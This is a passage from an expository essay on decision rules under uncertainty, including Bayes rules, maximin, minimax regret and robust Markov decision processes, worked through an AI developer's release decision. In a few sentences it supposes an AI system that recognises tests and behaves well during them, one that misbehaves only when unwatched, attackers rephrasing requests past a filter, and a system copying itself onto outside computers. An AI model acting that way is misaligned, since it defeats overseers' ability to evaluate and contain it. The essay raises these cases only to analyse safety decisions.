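With *p* = 1% and *k* = 10, this is 0.10/1.09, or about 9.2%. The first developer expects −1 from full release and 51.4 from restricted release. The second expects −0.9 and 47.2, which are the same figures divided by 1.09. Both choose restricted release, whereas a developer with a 1% prior and the original payoffs would choose full release.

Observing how the two developers respond to evidence would not distinguish them either. A clean test result divides the odds of danger by nine for both, so they still agree afterwards. The same is true of any further test whose error rates they agree on.

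A developer who knows both numbers can ignore this, because its choice depends only on their product. But it is a problem for anyone who tries to infer the developer's beliefs from its conduct. A regulator might see the first developer's caution, conclude that it assigns a probability of 9.2%, and then apply a tenfold weight for severity. That would count the severity twice and raise the prior to about 50%, which leads to withholding.

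Bets could separate probability from severity if the prize were worth the same in every state. Savage's axioms are supposed to guarantee something like this, but they exclude only some of the ways a prize's value can depend on the state, so we have to rule out the rest by convention. The assumption is also least plausible for catastrophes, because winning £1,000 is worth much less to someone who receives it during one.

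### States that include the evidence

Demski notes that an argument for using probabilities should not start by assuming some. The usual form of the theorem assumes the test's error rates. Demski removes this assumption by including the error in the description of the world. The release example then has four states instead of two, because the system can be sound or dangerous and the test can pass or flag it in either case.

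The theorem still holds, but it now excludes much less. Four of the nine non-randomised plans were inadmissible with two states, but all nine are admissible with four. One of them is the perverse plan of withholding after a clean result and choosing restricted release after a flag. This plan is a Bayes rule for a prior that assigns 40% each to a dangerous system that passes and a sound system that the test flags, and 10% each to the other two states. Under that prior, the probability of danger is 80% after a clean result and 20% after a flag, so the plan is optimal. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that wrongly treats a clean result as evidence of danger and a flag as evidence that the system is sound.

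Adding states can make other bad acts admissible too. The small pilot from the previous section becomes admissible if we add a state in which some hidden fault shows up only in a pilot, so that the pilot does better than every other act in that state. With a long enough list of states, nearly every act is best in some state, so dominance excludes almost nothing.

A Bayesian can keep the four states and require the prior to match the test's measured error rates. That restores the sensible plans, but the requirement comes from evidence about the test, not from the theorem. The requirement also depends on that evidence applying to the system in question, which is doubtful if the system can recognise a test and behave well during it.

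### Reckless priors

For safety, the most serious objection is that the theorem allows any prior, including a reckless one. A developer who puts the probability of danger at 0.1% expects 98.9 from full release and 59.9 from restricted release. If the safety test then flags the system, the probability rises only to 0.9%, so this developer still releases it fully. If the harm were a million instead of 1000, full release would still be admissible, though the developer would need a prior below about 0.004% to justify it without a test.

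A developer who has the test available and always chooses restricted release follows a dominated plan. A regulator who used admissibility as the licensing standard would therefore reject this developer and approve the one who ignores the flag.

Rougier's warning implies that switching to a Bayes rule would not necessarily help the rejected developer. Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, argues that the theorem shows every local optimum is Bayesian, but that a local optimum can still be far from the best. Steinhardt would prefer a slightly dominated rule that is close to the best. For example, always releasing fully is a Bayes rule and always choosing restricted release is not, yet switching from restricted to full release adds 920 to the loss if the system is dangerous.

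Steinhardt adds that minimax methods at least specify which rule to adopt, whereas the advice to "be Bayesian" leaves the prior open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is meant to be a background theory that explains why a method works when it does, not a toolbox of methods. That may be a good reason to study priors, but a developer deciding whether to release a system still has to choose a prior.

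Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the choice must rest on principles other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight, or the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing distinguishes them. In the release example with no test, indifference between "sound" and "dangerous" gives danger a probability of 50% and leads to withholding. If the developer instead lists two ways of being sound and one of being dangerous, indifference gives danger a probability of 33% and leads to restricted release. These principles may be reasonable, but they can be as hard to defend as the probabilities they are meant to supply.

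### Axioms that link choices

Some Bayesians rely on stronger assumptions than avoiding dominated rules. Savage's axioms require an agent to rank every possible act, including acts nobody will ever offer, and to keep those rankings consistent. One axiom is that if two acts have the same result in some state, changing that shared result should not affect which act the agent prefers. Together the axioms give the agent a single prior for all its choices, which answers the objection that it could use a different prior for each problem.

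Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, reaches a similar conclusion from decision trees, which are diagrams that show choices, chance events and discoveries about the state in order. He assumes that the agent has a rule for every finite tree with the given consequences, that the rule reaches the same consequences in any two trees that make the same ones available, and that its choice at any point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. If small changes in known odds also never cause abrupt changes in what is acceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. To derive probabilities for the states, Hammond also assumes that the state does not matter to the choice when it has no effect on what the agent receives, and that the same consequences are available in every state, with at least three that the agent ranks differently.

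These axioms exclude minimax regret, because removing an option it would not have chosen can change its choice among the rest. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the agent has reason to care about decision trees it will never face, and this is the kind of appeal to thought experiments that Demski hoped to avoid. The assumption about states also makes it difficult again to separate probability from severity. And an agent's choices might fit the axioms even if it never consulted a prior.

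*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) tries to avoid the complete class theorem's initial assumption of a utility function, which its author considers a weakness. In its setup, a leader chooses a successor who will face one of several scenarios. The leader's choices depend only on the list of *lotteries* on offer, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall distribution of outcomes as picking that candidate. The post proves that, among agents whose choices depend only on the lotteries, those that meet this condition are exactly the expected utility maximisers. This is relevant to AI systems that might modify themselves or build other systems. But the lotteries already contain probabilities, so the result does not explain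 how a developer without probabilities should get them.

### Working back to the prior

The theorem is more useful for examining a decision than for making one. Given the payoffs and the test's error rates, a regulator can calculate which priors would justify a developer's plan, without having a prior of its own. For example, full release even after a flag is justified only if the prior probability of danger is below 0.5%. If the regulator thinks all the dangerous-state payoffs should be ten times as large, the limit falls to about 0.05%. The developer then has to defend a figure below the limit, dispute the payoffs or change the plan.

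The same calculation can expose inconsistency between decisions. Suppose the developer would release the system fully in one market whatever the test showed, but chooses restricted release in a second market of equal size, where it must decide before the test. The first choice requires a probability of danger below 0.5%, and the second requires one above 4.2%. Together the two choices yield 160 if the system is sound and −1080 if it is dangerous. The developer would do better in both cases, with expected payoffs of 176 and −712, if it switched to restricted release after a flag in the first market and tossed a coin between full and restricted release in the second.

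## Maximin: choosing by the worst case

Maximin picks the act with the best worst-case payoff, so the developer doesn't have to find a defensible prior. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write Wald's rule as a formula, with *w*(*c*, *s*) for the payoff of act *c* in state *s*:

max over *c* of [ min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*) ]

Statisticians usually work with losses, and they call the same rule *minimax*. The minimax decision rule δ is the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is the maximum of *R*(θ, δ) over the states θ.

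In the release example, maximin leads to withholding, and the safety test doesn't change that. Any plan that sometimes releases the system has a negative expected payoff if the system is dangerous, because the test misses some dangerous systems. Even with a better test that caught 99.9% of them, releasing fully after a clean result and withholding after a flag would have an expected payoff of −1 if the system is dangerous, which is worse than the 0 from always withholding. A developer who follows maximin would therefore pay nothing for either test.

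### The game against Nature

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved theorems about two-person games in which one player wins what the other loses, and used them to show that minimax rules exist under weak conditions. In the release example, the developer picks the act, and an imaginary opponent, Nature, picks the state and gains whatever the developer loses. A *saddle point* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Withholding and "dangerous" form a saddle point because withholding has a payoff of 0 in either state, and no act has a payoff above 0 if the system is dangerous.

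Some games have no saddle point unless the players randomise. Suppose a sound system would help hospitals to repel cyberattacks, so that withholding it has a payoff of −100 instead of 0. The worst payoffs are now −1000 for full release, −80 for restricted release and −100 for withholding, so maximin favours restricted release if the developer cannot randomise. But if the developer chose restricted release, Nature would pick "dangerous". The developer would then prefer to withhold, and Nature would switch to "sound". The developer can do better by choosing restricted release with probability 5/12 and withholding otherwise, which has an expected payoff of about −33 in both states.

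Nature can randomise too, and its probabilities for the states amount to a prior. If the probability of danger is 2/3, restricted release and withholding both have an expected payoff of −33 and full release is far worse, so the developer can do no better than −33. The mixed plan guarantees an expected payoff of −33 under every prior. A probability of 2/3 is therefore the *least favourable prior*, the one at which the developer's best expected payoff is lowest. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* gives the general result, due to John von Neumann. In a finite game with randomisation, the highest expected payoff the developer can guarantee equals the lowest to which Nature can limit the developer, and the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior.

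With the original payoffs, the developer's best expected payoff falls as the probability of danger, *p*, rises, reaches 0 at 3/7 and stays there. Every *p* of 3/7 or more is therefore least favourable, and withholding is a Bayes rule for all of them. With the original test available, only probabilities of 27/31 (87.1%) or more are least favourable. As with minimax regret, these priors are not estimates of the danger. The website *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* likewise describes Nature as only a way of expressing the decision maker's pessimism, not a claim about reality.

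### Which worst case?

"The worst case" can mean the worst single outcome, the worst expected payoff across the states, or the worst expected payoff across several probability models. The table compares four plans by each standard. The last column covers probabilities of danger from 5% to 20%, all of which the developer is willing to defend.

| Plan | Worst outcome | Worst expected payoff in either state | Worst expected payoff for *p* from 5% to 20% |
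|---|---|---|---|
| Full release after a clean result, withhold after a flag | −1000 | −100 | 52 |
| Coin toss between full and restricted release after a clean result, withhold after a flag | −1000 | −54 | 47 |
| Restricted release whatever the result | −80 | −80 | 32 |
| Withhold whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wald's rule uses the middle column of figures, so it ranks the coin toss above always choosing restricted release. A regulator who wants to rule out any chance of losing 1000 needs the first column. The last column applies maximin to a set of priors, so its results depend on which priors the developer admits. Withholding ranks lowest there because the developer has excluded the high probabilities of danger that would justify it.

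### Worst-case planning in machines

Engineers use maximin for machines that act repeatedly, such as robots and software agents. They usually model the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the machine takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The probability of each new situation depends only on the current situation and the action. Engineers call these situations "states", but the unknown fact about the world, the counterpart of "sound or dangerous", is the full set of transition probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t* for some discount factor γ below 1.

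In a *robust* Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in an *uncertainty set*, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) suggests building the set from confidence intervals around observed frequencies. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy's worst-case guarantee has at least a 95% chance of holding.

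Take an agent that runs a service with two situations, working and permanently failed. While the service works, the agent can run it fast, for a reward of 10 per step, or carefully, for 6. A failed service earns nothing. The chance of failure at each step is somewhere between 5% and 30% for the fast setting and between 1% and 5% for the careful one, and γ is 0.9. The value *v* of a working service then satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

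*v* = max { 10 + 0.9 × 0.70 × *v*, 6 + 0.9 × 0.95 × *v* }

Each expression is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of still having a working service at the next step, calculated at that action's highest failure rate. We can solve the equation by starting with *v* = 0 and repeatedly replacing *v* with the value of the right-hand side, which gives 10, 16.3, 20.3, 23.3 and eventually 41.4. The fast setting has the higher value in the first three rounds, because a breakdown matters little with so few steps left. The careful setting has the higher value from the fourth round on. Always running fast guarantees only 27.0.

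A planner who used single estimates of 10% and 2% for the failure rates would choose the fast setting, with a return of 52.6 against 50.8 for the careful one. Choosing the careful setting instead lowers the return by less than 2 if those estimates are right and raises it by over 14 if both rates are at their highest. The method protects against bad probability models, but 41.4 is an average, and an unlucky agent on the careful setting can still fail at the first step.

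In larger problems, each situation *s* has its own equation:

*v*(*s*) = max over π of min over *P* of Σ_a π(*s*, *a*) Σ_s′ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*v*(*s*′) ]

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *P* gives the transition probabilities and *r* gives the rewards. Randomising can help, as Grand-Clément shows with another two-situation example. One unknown number governs both actions, and each extreme value makes a different action worthless. No single value is bad for both actions, so the best policy randomises, taking one of them about 73% of the time.

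Solving these equations one situation at a time gives the true worst case only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that Nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each situation independently of its choices in other situations. Without this assumption, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. If the set is rectangular, convex and compact, some policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal, and the max–min and min–max values are equal, as in von Neumann's theorem.

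Rectangularity remains standard. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes it throughout. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces the worst-case Bellman calculation to simpler projection problems for a broad class of rectangular sets. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 result that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow this step-by-step method without restricting the rewards.

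Assuming that the uncertainty set is rectangular can make a policy too cautious. Suppose an unknown fault makes a robot unreliable either on stairs or on ramps, but never on both. A rectangular set that covers the two possibilities also includes a robot that is unreliable on both, so the guarantee still holds but is lower than necessary.

Maximin can also remove the benefit of learning. Grand-Clément describes a machine that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always succeeds while the other always fails. The best policy tries one at random, then sticks with whichever action the result shows is right. But if the uncertainty set also includes every probability in between, the worst case is that both actions succeed half the time, and nothing the machine observes can improve on that. Engineers can shrink the set as data come in, but they have to add that step.

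### Guarantees and real opponents

The main argument for maximin is that it guarantees a minimum expected payoff without requiring agreement on a prior. A regulator who accepts the payoffs and the list of states can check the minimum that the developer claims. This is useful when they would never agree on the probability of a bad state, and when the developer has an incentive to underestimate it.

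The argument for maximin is stronger when there is a real opponent. A filter that blocks 99.9% of harmful requests chosen at random may offer little protection against an attacker who can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works. An AI model that misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was watching would deliberately produce the developer's worst case. Control engineers use the same kind of game even without an intelligent opponent. According to *Statistical game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it is central to H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers that limit the effect of the worst disturbance.

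Randomising protects against a real opponent only if the opponent cannot see the result before acting. In the hospital example, an opponent who could see whether the developer had drawn restricted release or withholding would lower the mixed plan's expected payoff to about −92, which is worse than the −80 from choosing restricted release outright.

This argument supports maximin more for filters and monitors than for the release decision. In the release decision, nobody picks the state in response to the developer's choice, because whether a finished system is sound does not depend on that choice.

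### Harsanyi's objection

Savage criticised Wald's rule for its pessimism in 1951. The best-known examples come from the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, because a car might hit them.

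The release example has the same feature. If restricted release gained a million with a sound system and lost only 1 with a dangerous one, maximin would still lead to withholding. Harsanyi calls this a failure of continuity, since behaviour depends entirely on an unfavourable possibility even as its probability approaches zero.

He also argues that anyone who follows maximin is in effect treating the worst possibility as certain, or nearly so. This is too strong for a single decision. Withholding in the release example is justified if the worst case has a probability of at least 43%, and if dying is a thousand times as bad as the Chicago job is good, refusing the flight is justified at a probability of only about 0.1%. But no single moderate probability could justify following maximin in every decision, whatever the payoffs.

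Harsanyi was responding to John Rawls's argument that people choosing the institutions of their society without knowing their place in it would use maximin. Rawls replied that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to small-scale cases. Harsanyi answered that his examples work just as well with hundreds of thousands of people, and asked at what number the principle was supposed to change. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertainty, and gave reasons for the first that do not rely on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that they disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had simply made an error in decision theory.

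A better reply to the Chicago example is that Rawls never recommended maximin for every uncertain choice. Sunstein (2024) sets out Rawls's three conditions for using it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and faces alternatives with outcomes that are hard to accept. The Chicago example fails the first two, because airline accident records provide probabilities and the better job matters a great deal to the chooser.

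Harsanyi answers that whenever maximin gives sensible results, maximising expected utility gives nearly the same ones. That may be true, but calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and under Rawls's conditions people can agree on an act without them. In the release example, the conditions count against full release, which gains only 40 over restricted release and risks losing an extra 920. They support withholding much less, since restricted release gains 60 over withholding and risks losing 80.

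### Sunstein on regulation and AI

Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers maximin as a rule for regulators and describes it as eliminating the worst-case scenario. He warns of serious problems when eliminating that scenario would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or potential "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own.

Wald's rule already allows for some of this, because it compares the worst case of every act, including the precaution. In the hospital example, withholding also carried a risk, and the maximin choice changed to restricted release. A regulator who considered only the worst case of releasing would miss that risk, but the fault would be an incomplete payoff table. Lost benefits are a problem for the rule itself. Maximin takes no account of how much good a sound system would do, so if it would withhold a new video game, it would also withhold a cure for cancer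 with the same worst payoffs.

Sunstein applies these points to AI, both for and against maximin. He asks whether the probability that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that Bayesians have any basis for an answer. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that spent heavily on removing one potential catastrophe after another could have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

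The philosopher Stephen Gardiner stays closer to Rawls than some other defenders do. He bases a precautionary principle on Rawls's three conditions and adds that the threat must be realistic, which would exclude far-fetched worst cases. Sunstein replies that the principle may be trivial, because everyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing, and real disputes are about expensive precautions. He also notes that defenders once offered genetically modified crops and nuclear power as good cases for maximin, and that these examples now look badly out of date.

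Sunstein does not reject maximin, however. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the two options offer similar possible gains, and the precaution requires giving up little. When catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he supports strong protective measures, including for AI, and accepts that some may prove unnecessary.

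He also defends the rule against the objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion. He replies that this objection presupposes probabilities the decision maker does not have. But he concedes that the objection can succeed when the decision maker knows the probability lies within a low range, and he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. For example, if the developer could show that the probability of danger was between 1% and 4%, full release would have the highest expected payoff throughout that range, but maximin over the two states would still lead to withholding.

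## Minimax regret

Maximin judges an act by its worst payoff, even when no available act would have done better in that state. Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book, as Dominitz and Manski recount, and proposed counting only the part of a bad result that a better choice would have avoided. That part is the act's *regret*, and minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest:

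min over *c* of { max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ] }

Here *c* is the act being assessed, and *d* ranges over all available acts. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) credits the rule to both Savage and the economist Jürg Niehans.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explains the criticism with a ladder that may be defective. Its owner can throw it away and buy another, at a cost of 1 whether or not the ladder is sound, or use it, which gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner must throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, and Savage thought this absurd. The regret is 2 for throwing away a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one. With a test that is right nine times in ten, an owner following minimax regret throws the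 ladder away if it fails the test and uses it with a probability of about 74% if it passes.

Savage called this quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional and thought it wrongly suggested that the decision maker would eventually learn how large the shortfall was. Wald never adopted the new version in print, though Savage reports that Wald was tentatively sympathetic. In the problems Wald considered typical, the best available payoff is zero in every state, so the two rules agree. They can disagree in the release example, where the best payoff is 100 if the system is sound and 0 if it is dangerous.

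### The rule in the release example

Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Act | Regret if sound | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Restricted release | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Restricted release with probability 5/7, otherwise withhold | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

A developer who has to pick a single act chooses restricted release, but randomising can lower the maximum expected regret. If the developer chooses restricted release with probability *q* and otherwise withholds the system, the expected regret is 40*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 60*q* when the system is sound and 80*q* when it is dangerous. Raising *q* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *q* = 100/140, or 5/7.

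To check that no other plan has a smaller largest regret, suppose the probability of danger is 3/7. Restricted release then has an average regret of (4/7 × 40) + (3/7 × 80) = 57.1, withholding has the same average, and full release averages 428.6. Every plan therefore averages at least 57.1. Since a plan's largest regret cannot be below its average, no plan's largest regret is below 57.1. The same calculation shows that the mixed plan is a Bayes rule for a prior of 3/7.

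This least favourable prior is the one at which the developer would gain the most, on average, by learning the truth before acting. At any prior, that average gain equals the lowest possible average regret. It is 40 + 40*p* for *p* between 1/24 and 3/7 and 100(1 − *p*) above 3/7, so it peaks at 3/7.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret gives the developer a reason to sacrifice some payoff for evidence. The original safety test reduces the largest regret from 57.1 to 35.3, so a developer who follows this rule would give up 20 units of payoff to run it.

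If the developer did have a single defensible prior, switching from expected payoff to expected regret would not change how the acts rank. Expected regret is the expected best payoff minus the act's expected payoff, and the expected best payoff is the same for every act. Halpern and Leung use a delivery robot to show how much can depend on that prior. The robot has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one or ten of them. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten, so continuing gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes has a payoff of 0. The robot can also open the box and count before deciding, which lowers its payoff by 4,999.

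Under a Bayes rule, the robot checks only if the probability of ten broken cupcakes is between 49.99% and 50.01%. Under minimax regret, it checks without using any probability, because checking has a regret of 4,999 in both states, while each of the other acts has a maximum regret of 10,000. But the check uses up almost half of what is at stake, and tossing a coin between continuing and going back has a maximum expected regret of 5,000, only 1 more. Almost any evidence about the height of the stairs would be a good enough reason not to check, even though checking looks like the behaviour people want from an AI agent that could act, stop or ask.

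### Randomising a safety decision

The figure of 57.1 is an average over the coin toss. After the toss, the developer either restricts release, with a possible regret of 80, or withholds, with a possible regret of 100. Compared with choosing restricted release outright, randomising therefore lowers the largest *expected* regret but raises the largest regret that can actually occur from 80 to 100. A regulator might reasonably care more about the second.

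The usual reason for randomising is to outwit an opponent, and the release decision has no real opponent. Savage also points out that, for someone with a prior, a mixture of acts is never strictly better than every act in it. A developer whose system hurt people would also find it hard to tell them that the decision had depended on a random number.

Manski suggests splitting a population between the options instead of tossing a coin. For example, a health planner can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest, which limits the damage from either kind of mistake. The developer could likewise offer restricted release to 5/7 of the eligible customers and withhold the system from the others. If gains and harms are proportional to the number of customers, the payoff is 42.9 if the system is sound and −57.1 if it is dangerous, and the regret is 57.1 in both states.

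The split works for harms that add up customer by customer, such as bad medical advice. It fails if a dangerous system could do all its damage through a single customer, for instance by copying itself onto outside computers. The split would still lose 80 if the system were dangerous, and would forgo part of the benefit if it were sound. For catastrophic risks of this kind, the developer has to choose between restricted release, whose largest regret is 80, and an actual coin toss.

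### Manski's defence

Manski recommends minimax regret because it measures how far a decision could fall short of the best choice, whatever the truth turns out to be. In a choice between two acts, the regret of a decision rule in a given state is the probability that it picks the wrong act, multiplied by the payoff lost when it does. Minimax regret therefore takes account of both wrongful release and wrongful delay, and weighs each by the loss it causes.

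Medical regulators usually rely on hypothesis tests instead. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticises the convention, entrenched in US drug approval, of allowing a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment when it is no better than the old one and a 10–20% chance of rejecting it when it is better. The theory of hypothesis testing does not justify these figures, which do not depend on how much patients lose from each error.

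Suppose an AI regulator borrowed the convention and let through 5% of dangerous systems while rejecting 20% of sound ones. In a choice between restricted release and withholding, the expected regret would be 0.05 × 80 = 4 for a dangerous system and 0.20 × 60 = 12 for a sound one, which suggests the standard is too strict. In a choice between full release and withholding, the figures would be 50 and 20, so the standard would be too lax.

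Some people will object to treating the two errors equally, because they think causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Minimax regret can reflect this view only through the payoffs. If the developer counted harms double, the choice without randomising would change from restricted release to withholding. With randomising, the probability of restricted release would fall from 71% to 45%. Minimax regret needs no prior, but it depends as much as any other rule on how people value the outcomes.

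Another difficulty is that the largest regret may occur in a state that nobody takes seriously. Savage discusses two related examples published by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. In a version for AI, a developer has run an agent 100 times and must forecast the probability that the next run fails, with a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). The maximin forecast is 50% whatever happened in the 100 runs, because its expected penalty is 0.25 at every true failure rate, and no forecast has a lower expected penalty if the true rate is 50%.

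The regret of a forecast is its squared distance from the true failure rate, so minimax regret does use the data. After *x* failures its forecast is (*x* + 5)/110, or 4.5% if there were no failures. This is a large improvement on 50%, but it is still too close to 50%, because the rule moves the forecast toward the rate at which the observed frequency is least accurate. If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected regret is about 21 times that of forecasting the observed frequency. The minimax regret forecast is more accurate only if the true rate lies between about 29% and 71%. Savage accepted this objection and concluded that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

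He thought a general defence was impossible in any case. Under minimax regret, someone offered an even-money bet that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970 would have to decide by tossing a fair coin, although almost anyone would have happily bet against it.

Savage defended the rule in some cases. Suppose a colleague urges full release because of a tip from an expert. The developer can answer that the mixed plan has an expected regret of at most 57.1, while full release could have a regret of 1000. Savage found such an answer persuasive, even for a Bayesian whose probabilities are vague, when the guaranteed maximum is small compared with the possible regret of the alternatives. Evidence that is easy to gather often makes that maximum small. In the release example, 57.1 is small compared with 1000 but large compared with the 100 that a sound system could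 earn, so the argument counts strongly against full release but is little help in choosing between restricted release and withholding.

### Options nobody chooses

Regret depends on the best payoff available in each state, so adding an option can change the decision even if nobody would choose that option. Suppose the developer could also recall an earlier product built on the same technology. The payoff is −100 if the system is sound, because customers lose a good product for nothing, and 50 if it is dangerous. The recall raises the best payoff in the dangerous state from 0 to 50, so every other act has 50 more regret in that state. Restricted release then has a largest regret of 130 and withholding still has 100, so a developer who cannot randomise switches from restricted release to withholding. A developer who can randomise lowers the probability of restricted release from 5/7 to 5/14,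 and neither developer ever chooses the recall.

The table gives the rule's choice for four lists of options. The last list includes publishing all the system's code and parameters, which nobody could take back. Publishing has a value of 200 if the system is sound and −10,000 if it is dangerous.

| Options available | Choice without randomising | Choice with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release, withhold | Withhold | Restricted release 3/7, withhold 4/7 |
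| The same, plus full release | Restricted release | Restricted release 5/7, withhold 2/7 |
| The same, plus full release and recall | Withhold | Restricted release 5/14, withhold 9/14 |
| The same, plus full release and publication | Restricted release | Restricted release 15/16, full release 1/16 |

The last row is alarming because the option to publish gives full release a probability of 1 in 16, even though nobody following the rule would publish. This happens because the option adds 100 to the regret of caution when the system is sound.

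Someone who controls the list can therefore steer the decision. A sales team that wants a release can add a plan with a spectacular payoff if all goes well, however terrible it would be otherwise. An opponent of release can add a plan that does unusually well if the system is dangerous. Gulko and Leung (2015) note in *Maximin Safety* that a dominated option never changes the regrets of the others, so the added option has to be the best one in some state. People, however, can be influenced even by a dominated option. In an experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, but 46% of another 115 chose it when they were also offered the option of an ugly pen, which almost nobody wanted.

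The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of the rule soon after Savage proposed it. Savage compared the rule to a shopper who would have bought chicken or ham but asks for duck on learning that the butcher also sells geese. He agreed that a rule with this feature cannot be picking the best act, but replied that nobody claimed it did, since people use the rule only when they have no workable idea of which act is best.

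A stronger reply is that the best attainable result is relevant. Once a recall is possible, withholding is no longer the best response to a dangerous system, and a developer who only withholds has failed to prevent some harm. This explains why the regrets should rise, but it doesn't fully explain why the choice should change. Withholding is still 80 better than restricted release if the system is dangerous and 60 worse if it is sound. The reply is convincing only to someone who wants to keep the largest shortfall small, perhaps because a public inquiry will later compare the decision with the best one available.

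Under minimax regret, adding a new option can change the choice among the existing ones, which makes more sense for a group than for an individual. Savage reinterpreted the rule for a committee whose members disagree, with each member's opinion taking the place of a state. He thought it would not be strange for a banquet committee about to order chicken to compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. Similarly, a board divided over an AI release might change its compromise when a new option appears that some members strongly prefer.

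Anyone applying minimax regret has to choose which options to measure regret against. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish these options, which may include some that are no longer available, from the ones a person can still take. Suppose a regulator bans full release. Without randomising, the rule selects restricted release if the developer still measures regret against full release, but withholding if the developer drops full release from the comparison. In the second case, the ban would have stopped a restricted release that the regulator had no objection to. A regulator who relies on minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options before anyone calculates regret, and should check which option sets the best payoff in each state.

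### Milnor's axioms

Every well-known rule of this kind has some comparable defect. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, compares maximin, minimax regret and two other rules by the axioms they satisfy. One of the other two, usually credited to Laplace, gives every state equal probability. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the other in 1951.

Hurwicz's rule uses only an act's best and worst payoffs. It multiplies the best by α, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision maker's optimism, and the worst by 1 − α, then adds the results. In the release example, the rule selects withholding if α is below 4/7, full release if α is above 23/24, and restricted release in between. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz derived the rule from axioms before Milnor's paper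 appeared, and took those axioms from Chernoff.

| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Row adjunction*: adding an act does not change how the others rank | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| *Column linearity*: adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | **No** | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| *Column duplication*: listing the same state twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
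| *Convexity*: averaging two equally good acts never gives a worse one | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Consistent ranking, symmetry between states, strict dominance, continuity, indifference to the scale of payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose the developer will receive 100 if the system is dangerous, whichever act the developer chooses. This payment cannot be a reason to prefer one act to another. But restricted release now has a worst payoff of 20 and withholding still has 0, so maximin selects restricted release instead of withholding. Regrets do not change, because the payment raises every payoff in the dangerous state, including the best one, by 100.

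The equal-probabilities rule applies the principle of indifference to decisions. It fails column duplication because listing two ways of being sound as separate states changes the choice from withholding to restricted release. Hurwicz's rule violates convexity. For example, if one act pays 1 only in the first of three states and another pays 1 only in the second, each has a value of α. A fair coin toss between them pays ½ on average in each of those two states and nothing in the third, so its value is only α/2.

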